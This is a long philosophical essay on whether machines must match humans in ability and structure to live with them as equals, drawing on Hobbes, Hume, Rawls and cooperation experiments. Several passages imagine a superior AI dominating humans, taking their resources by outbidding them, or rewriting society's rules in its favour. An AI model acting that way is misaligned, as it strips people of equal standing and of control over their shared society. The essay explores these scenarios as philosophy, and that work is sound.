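# Whether human-level machine intelligence must match the human mind in degree and structure for humans and machines to live as equals

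## The claim, its terms and its premises

Some political philosophers argue that people with conflicting interests can live together under a social contract, a set of laws and conventions that each member has reason to accept because the others do too. Until recently, the only possible members anyone had to consider were human, but progress in artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether machines could join, and on what terms.

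On one pessimistic view, humans and machines can share a society as equals only if the machines' minds are about as capable as human minds and similar to them in structure. If either condition fails by a wide margin, one side will come to dominate the other, or the society will break down. Meeting both conditions may not be enough, since humans closely resemble one another in both respects and have still enslaved one another. Machines far less capable than humans would fail the first condition, as would machines far more capable, though most of the literature deals with the latter.

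The claim is based on the idea that human politics developed around one kind of creature. In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe existing moral and political theories as fitted to beings who are "mortal, embodied, vulnerable, roughly equal in capacities" and who need one another to survive. A machine might meet few of those descriptions.

### Human-level, degree and structure

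A machine has human-level intelligence if it performs about as well as an ordinary adult across most kinds of thinking. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving the same tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tasks would cover ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would then calculate what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms in each faculty. A machine above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample in every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all of them would match almost anyone in it.

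*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" gives no fixed point of comparison. People differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine them into one score. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. Sampling answers part of this objection by turning the variation among people into a scale, but the choice of tasks remains open. A sociological comparison is still the right kind for an argument about living together, because the question is how a machine compares with the people around it.

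*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This is well beyond human-level intelligence because people can pool their efforts. A machine that outperforms every adult in a town individually may still not outperform them all working together.

The argument depends on two properties of a mind, degree and structure. *Degree* is how capable the mind is, overall or in a given skill. *Structure* is how it is made and how it lives: its motives, profile of skills, speed, lifespan and whether anyone can copy it. Burnell and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Their ten faculties cover what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism, and they treat its response speed and its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, separately. The distinction is not always clear. Hendrycks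 and colleagues count speed as one of ten components of general intelligence, whereas Burnell's group exclude it from their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Speed fits better under structure, since a machine could reason far faster than a person without reasoning any better.

Degree and structure can vary independently. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that even an AI system of broadly human-level ability could easily split itself into several agents and persist indefinitely. It would match humans in degree but differ sharply in structure. Conversely, a person who bought a much better brain would have human motives but far more than human ability.

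### Hibbard's three assumptions

In July 2005, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sketched a forerunner of the argument in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005). He described a long trend towards human equality, visible in the abolition of slavery across most of the world, the shift from monarchy to democracy and the spread of public education. He attributed the trend to two features of human nature: people have roughly equal intelligence, and they have social values, such as sympathy and guilt, which evolved because cooperation benefits individuals. Hibbard thought that machines much more intelligent than people would remove the rough equality of intelligence, but that designers could choose the machines' motives, whereas evolution fixed those of humans.

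The fuller version came three years later. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, listed three assumptions beneath the social contract that people rarely question:

- Humans all have roughly the same intelligence. People rely on this when they say that a competitive economy offers equal opportunity.
- Humans have roughly the same motives. Tax codes and many other laws depend on guesses about what moves people.
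- Humans have limited and roughly equal lifespans. Pensions can run indefinitely past a certain age because lives end, and inheritance taxes rely on death to stop family fortunes from growing for ever.

Hibbard expected intelligent machines and modified human brains and bodies, which he called the "technologies of mind and life", to end all three during the twenty-first century.

The assumption that humans are equal in intelligence looks false at first sight, but Hibbard defended it with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Computers had already matched the skill that set Kasparov apart from other people, but they were nowhere near the command of language and movement he shared with everyone. The differences between humans are small compared with what they have in common. Machines have since become fluent in language, which dates the example, but they mastered chess decades earlier,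 which fits Hibbard's point.

He thought that minds too far apart in intelligence might be unable to hold a meaningful conversation. He also expected them to have unequal rights, because the law already adjusts rights and duties to mental capacity. Many countries have separate courts for children, and a person who cannot understand that an act is wrong may escape legal responsibility for it. His last concern was wealth. Some people become nearly a million times richer than the average, even though human intelligence varies little. If such fortunes could buy intelligence in proportion, and if their owners never died, he expected that a few people would eventually "own and rule the world". The rulers in this scenario are enhanced humans, and they are dangerous because they combine greater ability and longer life with ordinary self-interest.

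Hibbard's position therefore differs from the pessimistic claim, because he did not think that likeness to humans makes a powerful mind safe. He predicted that superintelligent minds with values like those of present-day humans would shut ordinary people out of important decisions, just as adults now exclude children. He also feared minds with a single simple aim, such as raising a company's profits. His remedy was a difference in structure, a new contract that would allow greater-than-human intelligence only to minds that value everyone's long-term life satisfaction. If he was right, similar motives are harmless between minds of equal ability but may be dangerous when their abilities are unequal.

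### Three senses of "equals"

Hibbard treated equality mostly as having the same rights and obligations. Contemporary relational egalitarians make finer distinctions. These philosophers think equality depends more on how people relate to one another than on how much each person owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) covers three ideals in its survey of their work, all of which the word "equals" can conflate.

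*Equal standing* means that a member's claims count as much as anyone else's in morality and law, and that others do not treat the member as an inferior. *Freedom from domination* means that nobody has the power to interfere with the member at will. Someone who has that power dominates the member even if they never use it. *An equal part in common decisions* means having as much power as anyone else to shape the terms on which members live together.

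One of these can be missing while the others are present. Suppose a town council has five human and four machine members, all of about the same ability. Every member has one vote, and an independent court protects them all from interference. The machines lack only equal standing, because the town's compensation rules value damage to a machine member at half the value of the same damage to a human.

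Now suppose the rules give every loss equal weight and every member an equal vote, but one machine member alone controls the waterworks, and no court or contract can stop it from cutting off a household. Even if it never does, the other members live under domination despite their equal standing and votes. The machine members would likewise be dominated if the human mayor alone could switch off their servers at will.

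In a third arrangement, the court protects everyone and everyone's losses count equally, but the machine members can only speak, not vote. They are like foreign residents in many countries, who are protected by the courts but cannot vote in national elections. A gap in ability can also deprive members of a say, though less visibly. For example, every member may vote on the budget, but if only the machines that drafted it can understand it, the human members approve it without being able to check it.

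The cases would be less separate in a real council. A member who depends on a colleague's goodwill for water may hesitate to vote against that colleague, so domination can weaken an equal vote without any change in the rules.

Not everyone agrees that living as equals takes all three. Some relational egalitarians stress standing and others stress power. The case for including common decisions owes much to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, and Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) set out his reasoning in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account...*. People usually cannot escape political decisions at will, governments back those decisions with the threat of force, and no higher authority can overrule them. Kolodny holds that people who live under such decisions without an equal say live as subordinates. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen note that one could accept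 this and still deny that justice requires an equal say, since a thing can be valuable without being owed. They add that the ideal applies only to parties who are socially related, which on a natural reading takes some ability to communicate or interact. Machines that lived entirely apart from humans would therefore be neither their equals nor their inferiors in the relevant sense.

### The argument in four premises

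With these terms in place, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans and machines live as equals only if they have equal standing, freedom from domination and an equal part in common decisions.
2. A large gap in degree destroys these equalities.
3. A large difference in structure destroys them, even between minds of the same degree.
4. The resulting inequality ends in domination or in the breakdown of the shared society.

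Premises 1 to 3 together imply that equality requires a match in both degree and structure. They are stronger than they need to be, because premise 1 requires all three equalities, so a mismatch would only have to destroy one of them. The more demanding the definition of "equals", the easier the rest is to prove. Under a demanding definition, it is enough to show that a superior machine would have outsized influence over the town budget. Someone who thinks equal standing is enough can accept that the machine would have this influence and still deny that equality would be lost.

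Premise 2 has long-standing support in the view, associated with David Hume and John Rawls, that rules of justice apply among parties of roughly equal power. Premise 3 has less support, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a reason to doubt it, though they accept most of the facts that make it tempting. They expect artificial persons, if any ever exist, to differ radically from humans in identity, lifespan and needs. But, following Rawls, they hold that any agent with a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue its own idea of a good life is free and equal on that basis. They do not think current AI systems meet this condition. In their view, the differences between humans and artificial persons affect which claims each can make, but not whether those claims count.

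Premise 4 is a prediction about where an unequal relationship leads, unlike premises 2 and 3, which concern whether a relationship counts as equal. The council whose machine members cannot vote is unequal from its first meeting, but it might last for generations with its courts working and nobody at anyone's mercy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect the arrival of artificial persons to bring deep and permanent change, but they think a liberal society should be able to admit them without collapsing.

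Part of premise 4 can look true by definition. Freedom from domination is one of the three equalities, so a mismatch that destroys it has already produced domination. The premise adds something only if it means that losing equal standing or an equal vote also leads to domination or breakdown. "Breakdown" is also vague, since it could cover anything from a civil war to a peaceful separation.

A model by the philosopher Aydin Mohseni shows why the prediction needs separate support. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), he studies humans and AI dividing resources, and asks when the relationship is a mutualism, meaning that each side does better than it would without the other. He separates the claim that mutualism ends once the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them from the claim that humans are then worse off than before AI existed. The second claim follows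 only if humans lose something when cooperation stops. An AI that could get everything it wanted without using what humans have would end the partnership but leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni adds that an AI with insatiable goals would want human resources, and could take land and energy without war by outbidding people for them. But a gap in ability does not establish that an AI would have such goals, so this is a further assumption.

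His distinction concerns welfare rather than domination. If an overwhelmingly strong AI leaves people in peace, they may lose no wealth and still live at its discretion.

### Alignment and leverage

Two further terms describe what might keep a mismatched society from going wrong. *Alignment* is the extent to which an AI's goals include what is good for humans. Mohseni expresses it as a number α between 0 and 1, the weight that the human payoff carries in the AI's own:

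AI's payoff = (1 − α) × output towards its own goal + α × human payoff

At α = 0 the AI gives humans resources only in exchange for what they supply, and at α = 1 the AI and humans have no conflict. In this model, "goals" and "care" are summaries of what the AI reliably does, not claims about its inner life.

*Leverage* is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do to it, if they fail to agree. Humans have leverage over an AI if it depends on their labour, chips or power stations, or if they can damage what it is trying to achieve. A weak party can have a lot of leverage if, for example, it owns the only well in a desert.

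In the town with the waterworks, if only human engineers can repair the pumps, they have leverage over the machine in charge, whatever its goals are. If the machine's goals include the residents' welfare, the water will flow even when the residents have no leverage. But they will then depend on the machine's goodwill for water, so alignment can protect people's interests without freeing them from domination. The engineers' leverage can check the machine's power, but the rest of the town benefits only if the engineers act on its behalf. An aligned machine also need not be humanlike. People often disregard one another's good despite having human motives, and a mind with very different motives could make human welfare its main concern. Mohseni notes that if machines remain tools with no goals of their own, the second party in the bargain is whoever controls them, and α measures how much those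 people care about everyone else.

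## Rough equality of power as a condition of justice

The argument's second premise is that a large gap in ability destroys equality. It draws on the old idea that people have reason to accept restraints that others also accept, because they can hurt one another and gain from one another's help. A machine that humans could neither hurt nor help would lack that reason. Some philosophers go further and conclude that a party so much stronger than the rest owes them no justice.

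### Hobbes on natural equality

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), based his account of government on the claim that people are equal by nature. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but he thought the differences too small to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". A weak person can kill a strong one by stealth, or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes considered minds even more equal than bodies. He equated practical good sense with experience, which people gain at the same rate if they apply themselves to the same things. He made an exception for science, a skill he thought very few people had.

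Hobbes builds the rest of his argument on this equality. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies if they cannot both have it. Each knows the other may attack, which makes it sensible to attack first. Without a power strong enough to keep them all in check, people live in constant readiness to fight, and nobody has much reason to plant a field that someone else may seize. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life give everyone a reason to submit to a common ruler who can punish those who break their agreements, since, in Hobbes's view, promises are worthless without that threat.

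Equality therefore causes both the war and the agreement that ends it. If one party is strong enough to win, it may instead spare the defeated in return for their obedience, and Hobbes counted the result as a commonwealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he regarded such a government as no less legitimate than one set up by agreement, so long as it protects its subjects. A machine that overpowered humanity and kept the peace might meet this standard, though humans would live at its mercy. On Hobbes's account, then, a great imbalance of power leads more readily to domination than to social collapse.

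Humans might still match a stronger machine by acting together. Hobbes thought that people have enough allies to be safe when the enemy can see that the odds do not favour an attack, so the number they need is not fixed. He also thought that numbers alone do not help, since people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way and lose to a small group that agrees. Rough equality between humans and a machine would therefore depend on both how well humans coordinated and how capable the machine was. Attacking by stealth might work less well against a machine than against a person, because a machine with copies elsewhere would survive the loss of any one of them.

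Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes a rival reading, on which Hobbes held that people must acknowledge one another as equals, though he did not think they were equal in fact, because disputes about who is superior would otherwise never end. In *The Elements of Law*, an earlier work, Hobbes states it as a law of nature "that every man acknowledge other for his equal", and he calls breaking this law pride.

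This reading looks more promising for a society of humans and machines, since parties of very different ability could acknowledge one another in the same way. But the duty to acknowledge others exists for the sake of peace. It applies to people who would otherwise fight over their rank, as Hobbes expected them to, because nearly everyone believes themselves wiser than their neighbours. A machine that could win any such fight with little loss to itself could have peace without acknowledging anyone. So this reading does not require equal ability, but it still requires the weaker party to have some power to disturb the peace.

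### Hume's weak creatures

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining conditions in which they would not be. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. If people cared as much for others as for themselves, they would not need promises or boundary stones. Hume also saw no crime in shipwreck survivors seizing whatever would save them, whoever owned it before. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work produces more of them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing.

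Hume then added a condition that, as Baier noted in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), was not in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. He imagined a species living among humans that could reason but was too weak in body and mind ever to resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humans would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could have no rights or property against humans. They would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it, and only human kindness would protect them. Hume would not call this arrangement a society, because he thought society "supposes a degree of equality".

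Hume argues that rules of justice bind people because keeping them is useful. Restraint towards a creature that can never retaliate brings the stronger party no benefit, so the rules do not cover such a creature. By this reasoning, a machine vastly more capable than humans would owe them gentle treatment at most.

Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that Brian Barry similarly thought Hume's position implied that if humans encountered a technologically superior species, justice would be suspended immediately, even among humans. It does not obviously follow that justice would be suspended among humans. Hume held that rules of justice develop wherever they are useful, first within a family and then among families and whole societies, and that they stop where their usefulness stops. Humans controlled by a stronger species might still find it useful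 to keep their promises to one another.

In Hume's account, self-sufficiency can put beings outside justice, as superior strength can. He imagined humans who could each survive and reproduce without any help or contact. They would gain nothing from mutual restraint, and he thought them as incapable of justice as of conversation. A machine that could maintain itself and build its successors without human labour would partly fit this description, though it would still have a reason for restraint if humans could damage it.

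After describing the weak creatures, Hume turned to real cases and said that the description plainly fitted animals. The superiority of Europeans over the people he called "barbarous Indians", he wrote, had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them as towards animals. Europeans had then thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He added that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them all property, although women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights.

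These cases raise problems for Hume's argument. He wrote that Europeans *imagined* themselves to be so much stronger than the peoples they colonized that they owed them no justice, which suggests that they were wrong. The stronger party decided whether the weaker one was weak enough to fall outside justice, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. Hume also called men's rule over women a "severe tyranny", which is an odd description if men owed women no justice, though he could reply that it offended against humanity. But he relied on humanity to protect those who fell outside justice, and Europeans abandoned it along with justice.

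Zagorac thinks humanity, in Hume's sense, would probably protect a weak species poorly. It depends on sympathy, the capacity to pick up what others feel. People can feel for anyone, including strangers and characters in plays, but they act mostly for those close to them. A weak species' protection would therefore depend largely on whether the stronger species felt close to it.

Baier believes Hume had relations between the sexes in mind when he added the equality condition. Hume's remarks on women show that "the strong" may be an alliance. Men had the bodily force to oppress women only while they stayed united, and women gained rights by winning some of them over. In the same way, humans who could not match all machines combined might find allies among them if the machines had different owners or conflicting goals.

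### Rawls's circumstances of justice

John Rawls adopted much of Hume's account. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions under which rules of justice are possible and needed. They include moderate scarcity of goods and people living in the same territory at the same time. People are also similar enough in their physical and mental powers that nobody can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can join forces to block anyone's plans.

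The remaining circumstances concern the people themselves. Their needs are similar or complementary enough for cooperation to benefit them all, but they have different plans for their lives and make conflicting claims on what they produce together. Their knowledge and judgement are limited, and they disagree about religion, philosophy and politics.

A machine far more capable than humans would satisfy many of these conditions. If it needed land and electricity, its claims would conflict with those of humans wherever those resources were scarce. Its knowledge would still be limited. But it might be able to dominate everyone else, and humans might be unable to block its plans even by joining forces. And if it gained nothing from human work, cooperation would not benefit both sides.

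A machine could have great ability and still lack the power to dominate anyone. Suppose a system outperformed every living mathematician but ran on a single computer that its owner could unplug. It would be at the owner's mercy, and the circumstances of justice would not hold because the machine would be too weak. Premise 2 therefore needs a further argument that greater ability leads to greater power.

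Even a machine that met all of Rawls's conditions might need different rules, partly because, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, it would have different motives for cooperating than humans do.

### Disability and dependence

If justice holds only among people of similar power, it seems to leave out those who most need it. Martha Nussbaum, as summarised by Zagorac, argues that the approach of Hume and Rawls excludes people with physical and mental disabilities. Few people would accept that someone has a weaker claim to justice because they cannot move or speak. The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that everyone starts life unable to survive alone, and many people end it that way. Carers also have little bargaining power, because they cannot easily leave the person in their care.

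Rawls responded by first settling the basic case, in which he assumed that citizens can cooperate throughout their lives, and leaving severe disability to a later stage of his theory. Nussbaum objects to the postponement itself because it gives people with severe disabilities no part in shaping the basic principles. Simon Hope, whom Zagorac also cites, denies that Hume's condition excludes any human being. Hume wrote of a separate species, and Hope takes rough equality of power to reflect how much human beings depend on one another.

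Baier points out more generally that rules can protect people who had no hand in making them. Children, for example, have rights under laws that only adults pass. Human dependants get this protection partly because lawmakers have reasons to include them. Lawmakers were all children once, any of them may become disabled, and most love somebody who depends on care.

A powerful machine would have had no childhood and might not expect to grow old. It could still grant rights to humans, but only if its goals gave it a reason to, so humans' protection would depend on the machine's alignment. Hope's reply offers humans even less protection, because a machine is much more like Hume's separate species than a disabled person is.

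### Why the strong obey rules, and why they should

Baier suggests a charitable reading of Hume, on which the weak cannot count on rules that serve the strong to protect them. That is a claim about what the strong are likely to do. The argument from rough equality can shift from it to a different claim, that the strong commit no injustice when they take what they like.

The argument plausibly explains why powerful people keep to rules. Hume's own example supports it, since he traced the Europeans' conduct to their superiority over the people they colonised. But the same example counts against the argument as a justification. If justice depended on the victims' ability to retaliate, the colonisers would have done no injustice until their victims had acquired enough weapons. Hume could answer that the colonisers violated the laws of humanity rather than justice. But people who depend on another's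 humanity cannot demand decent treatment as a right, so they lack equal standing however kindly they are treated.

Hobbes held that people should keep the laws of nature when they can do so safely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators still disagree about whether he meant these laws as prudent advice, divine commands or moral requirements of some other kind. If they are only prudent advice, a machine that was safe whatever it did would have little reason to follow them.

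Rawls's theory separates these questions more sharply. Rough equality helps to determine when a society needs rules of justice, but a person's strength plays no part in deciding what the rules should be. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own strength, intelligence or social position. Since nobody knows who is strong, nobody can use their strength to bargain for better terms. The people choosing do know general facts about psychology, economics and biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains.

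If machines took part in Rawls's choice behind the veil of ignorance, each party would have to allow that it might turn out to be human, so a superior machine could not use its superiority to justify better terms for itself. However, his circumstances of justice may imply that questions of justice do not arise where one party can dominate the rest. Whether a machine could take part at all depends on his account of who counts as a person.

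Hobbes and Hume therefore give premise 2 limited support. They give reasons to expect that a large gap in power would weaken the motive for treating others as equals, but they do not show that it would cancel the duty to do so.

### Cooperation among unequal players

How far the motive weakens is partly an empirical matter. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied it with a mathematical model and an experiment. In their game, each player receives an income every round, called an endowment, and decides what share of it to pay into a common pot. The game multiplies each payment by the player's own productivity and then divides the pot equally among all the players, whether or not they paid in. With n players, one player's payoff for the round is:

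payoff = (1/n) × (sum of everyone's productivity × amount contributed) + amount kept

Productivity is greater than 1 but less than n, so a contribution increases the group's total, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. In a single round, each player does best by contributing nothing. If the game continues, players can stop contributing in response to a partner who stops.

Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Hauser and colleagues proved that everyone can go on contributing everything, with nobody better off by stopping, only if each player who has an endowment meets this condition:

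(δ/n) × (sum of the other players' productivity × endowment) ≥ (1 − own productivity/n) × own endowment

The left side is what the player would lose if the others stopped contributing. The right side is what the player gains immediately by keeping the endowment. The other players' leverage therefore depends on both how much they have and how productive they are with it.

The condition always fails if one player has nearly everything. If two players each have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation is impossible once one has more than four times the other's endowment, even if the game is certain to continue. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer player's is 1.3, the limit rises to thirteen times, because the richer player gets back 0.95 of every token they contribute and so gains little by keeping it.

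For the experiment, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them. Each pair was to play at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance of happening. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity. Of the 218 pairs, 203 finished. In the table, the values of δ follow from the condition above, and the last two columns give the experimental results. The gain is the amount by which a pair's earnings exceeded its endowments.

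| Arrangement | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share contributed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments only | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities only | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| More productive player richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
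| Less productive player richer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Pairs with unequal productivity but equal endowments contributed about as much as fully equal pairs, although Hauser and colleagues did not test that comparison statistically. Unequal endowments alone cut contributions by about a third.

Cooperation was worst when the less productive player was the richer one. In those pairs, 85.9% of the time the poorer player gave at least as large a share of their income as their partner had in the previous round, but the richer player did so only 44.9% of the time. Richer players often matched the number of tokens their partner gave, which was a much smaller share of their own income.

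Inequality helped in one arrangement, in which the more productive player also had the larger endowment. These pairs gained the most, though they did not cooperate significantly more than pairs with the same productivities and equal endowments. They gained more because a larger share of the money passed through the more productive player. The less productive player earned only slightly less, 70.8 tokens a round on average, compared with 72.2 when endowments were equal.

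In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated the experiment in person with students in Beijing, as part of a larger study of more than 1,600 people. Hilbe also worked on the original experiment, so the replication is not fully independent. Pairs again gained most when the more productive player was richer, and so did groups of four. Pairs contributed about 70% of their endowments in the three arrangements that had worked well in the original experiment, and about 55% when the less productive player was richer.

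The advantage disappeared in a second game, in which players received a fixed reward only if their combined contributions reached a threshold, much as a flood wall is little use until it is high enough. Unequal endowments now reduced the group's earnings whichever player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the players disagreed about what was fair. A richer player may think that everyone should give the same amount, and a poorer one that everyone should give the same share of their endowment. Pairs missed the threshold most often in the early rounds, but unequal groups of four kept missing it throughout.

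Other studies also suggest that the size of the gap matters. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that more productive players should have larger endowments, but that the ideal gap is smaller if the aim is resilient cooperation rather than the highest total payoff. Earlier experiments on unequal endowments gave mixed results, according to *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (2023). In one of them, Keser and colleagues found significantly lower contributions under strong inequality than under weak inequality.

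### From pairs of people to humans and machines

These findings support a weaker claim than premise 2. People cooperated when they differed in productivity, and even when one player had three times the other's income, if the richer player was also the more productive. They cooperated much less when the richer player had little to lose from the other's refusal to cooperate. The mathematical condition behind this pattern does not depend on human psychology, so it would also apply to a machine that pursued its own payoff under the same rules.

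Hilbe is cautious about applying such models to real problems. He told Nautilus that "by solving the simple model, we don't solve the climate change problem". The gaps between players in the experiments were small compared with the gaps people worry about between humans and machines. The richer player had three times the other's income, and the more productive player was less than one and a half times as productive. The gaps also stayed the same from round to round, without the feedback between wealth and intelligence that Hibbard predicted in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*.

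The players were also all human. Wang and colleagues' simulations of the pot-sharing game best matched the real results when they assumed that players respond to their partner's last move and dislike giving a different share from their partner. A rich human player may keep contributing partly because stopping seems unfair. A machine might not have that dislike, and would then stop contributing as soon as stopping benefited it.

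The most important difference is that the rules of the experiments prevented players from stealing each other's tokens, refusing to divide the pot or leaving to produce alone. A rich player could be stingy, but could not dominate the other in Rawls's sense. The experiments therefore measured how well unequal players cooperate when software enforces the rules on both. A machine able to take what humans own, or to keep everything it produced, would not face those limits, and a sufficiently powerful one might be able to change the rules.

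## Whether equal standing requires equal ability

A machine strong enough to change the rules in its own favour might still be wrong to do so. Whether it would be wrong depends on what gives anyone equal standing, and on whether a much better mind would have stronger claims than other minds.

Most people think humans can have equal standing without having equal abilities. A court treats the murder of a dull person as no less serious than the murder of a brilliant one. But when people explain why humans have stronger claims than animals, they usually point to reason, self-awareness or moral judgement, and some humans have more of these than others. If reason gives humans a higher standing than chimpanzees, it is hard to see why greater reason should not give a genius a higher standing than other people. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the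 "Singer Problem", after Peter Singer, who used it to challenge the privileged status of humans over animals. The same problem arises if standing depends on the capacity to care for others, because some people have more of that too, as Floris (2023) notes in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*.

Arneson doubts that membership of the human species can by itself justify equal standing, even though all humans share it equally. If aliens that looked like green slime could reason and run their own lives, people could not justifiably deny them respect for being slime. He also considers whether each species may favour its own members. That would at most permit favouritism, and machines could claim the same permission.

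### Rawls's range property

Rawls based equality on what he called a *range property*. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the centre. Rawls thought being a moral person works the same way. People have a sense of justice and a capacity to pursue a good life to different degrees, but everyone who has both to a minimum degree counts equally. Someone with a gift for impartiality may make a better judge, but has no greater claim on society. By the same reasoning, a machine could be much cleverer than any human and still have the same standing.

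Arneson accepts that Rawls chose the right sort of features, but objects that Rawls neither says where the minimum lies nor explains why differences above it should not matter. He has the same worry about the view, drawn from Immanuel Kant, that a capacity for rational agency gives all persons equal status. He compares that view to one that gives first-class citizenship to everyone over six feet tall. If height determines status, someone well over six feet should outrank someone who barely qualifies. A wide band of borderline cases would stop a tiny difference in ability from making a huge difference in status, but it would not explain why a saintly genius and someone just above the band are equals.

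Arneson also looks for a capacity that people either have or lack. One candidate, from Kant, is the power to set oneself a goal. Arneson imagines a creature that does this only three times in its life, ten years apart, and chooses lunch each time. It has the power, but few would call it a person for that reason. People value the ability to choose sensibly, at a reasonable pace and in response to complicated reasons, and that ability comes in degrees.

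A better answer starts from the threshold's purpose, which for Rawls is to mark the ability a person needs to be a fully cooperating member of society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this makes the threshold principled, because anyone below it cannot play a citizen's part. Ability above the threshold makes someone better at taking part but does not raise their standing. In the same way, a racing driver and a nervous commuter who have both passed the driving test have the same right of way.

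This does not fully answer Arneson, who could still ask why people who cooperate adequately should have the same standing as those who cooperate excellently. The minimum ability required also depends on the society. If machines did most of the work and wrote laws too complex for any human to follow, humans might be unable to cooperate fully and so lose their claim to equal standing. They could reply that the society had excluded them by its own choices, as it would if it published its laws only in Latin.

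### Carter on not looking inside

The philosopher Ian Carter gives a different reason to ignore differences above the threshold. *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (Carter 2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. For example, a polling clerk checks that a voter is registered but does not assess the voter's grasp of economics. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) adds that this does not require pretending that people are equally able. He argues that societies construct moral and political status and should base it on the range property alone.

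People assess one another's abilities when they hire a surgeon or pick a chess partner. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, describes two versions of the duty of opacity that allow for this. One applies only to the state's dealings with citizens. The other also forbids individuals to assess one another's basic capacities as agents, and forbids the state to assess some less basic ones. Under either version, a private hospital could presumably hire a machine surgeon for its results, but a government could not give the machine's complaints extra weight because of its intelligence.

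Carter's argument could hold even if the gap in ability were very large. Arneson discusses a more modest case for equality: people judge one another's abilities badly and with prejudice, so treating everyone alike is a sensible rule of thumb. That case would weaken if a machine beat every human on every test. Carter's argument would not depend on the tests being unreliable, because it concerns what people may do with knowledge of one another's abilities. It would also apply to machines, so a machine that could predict a person's every mistake would have to disregard this when deciding how much the person's claims counted.

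Opacity protects only those above the threshold, but someone has to examine candidates to find out who is above it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar propose a presumption in favour of the candidate. They think it would insult a human to test their sense of justice before letting them vote, and that an artificial agent with apparently equal moral competence and autonomy should not have to prove itself either.

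Christiano (2014) defends equality based on rationality but ends with two options, neither of which he finds entirely satisfactory. One accepts that differences in rational capacity bring some differences in status. The other, which he slightly prefers, treats differences above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which call for some redistribution but leave status unchanged. If the second option were applied to machines, a machine with a superior mind would have no higher status than a human, and might be obliged to share some of what it earned through its abilities.

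### Standing above that of persons

If there is a threshold between animals and persons, there might be another above persons. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings whose minds exceed human minds by more than human minds exceed those of the most advanced animals. They also live much longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. McMahan measures standing mainly by how much good would justify sacrificing someone. Suppose people agree that killing one innocent person is permissible only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from wrongful killing. He thinks killing one person could then be permissible to save 950 supra-persons, or perhaps 900. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

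McMahan chose these numbers only for illustration, but his example shows that lower standing need not be very low. Ordinary humans in the example are no longer equals, yet they keep most of their protection. Animals have far less protection, since most people will sacrifice them for a slightly better meal.

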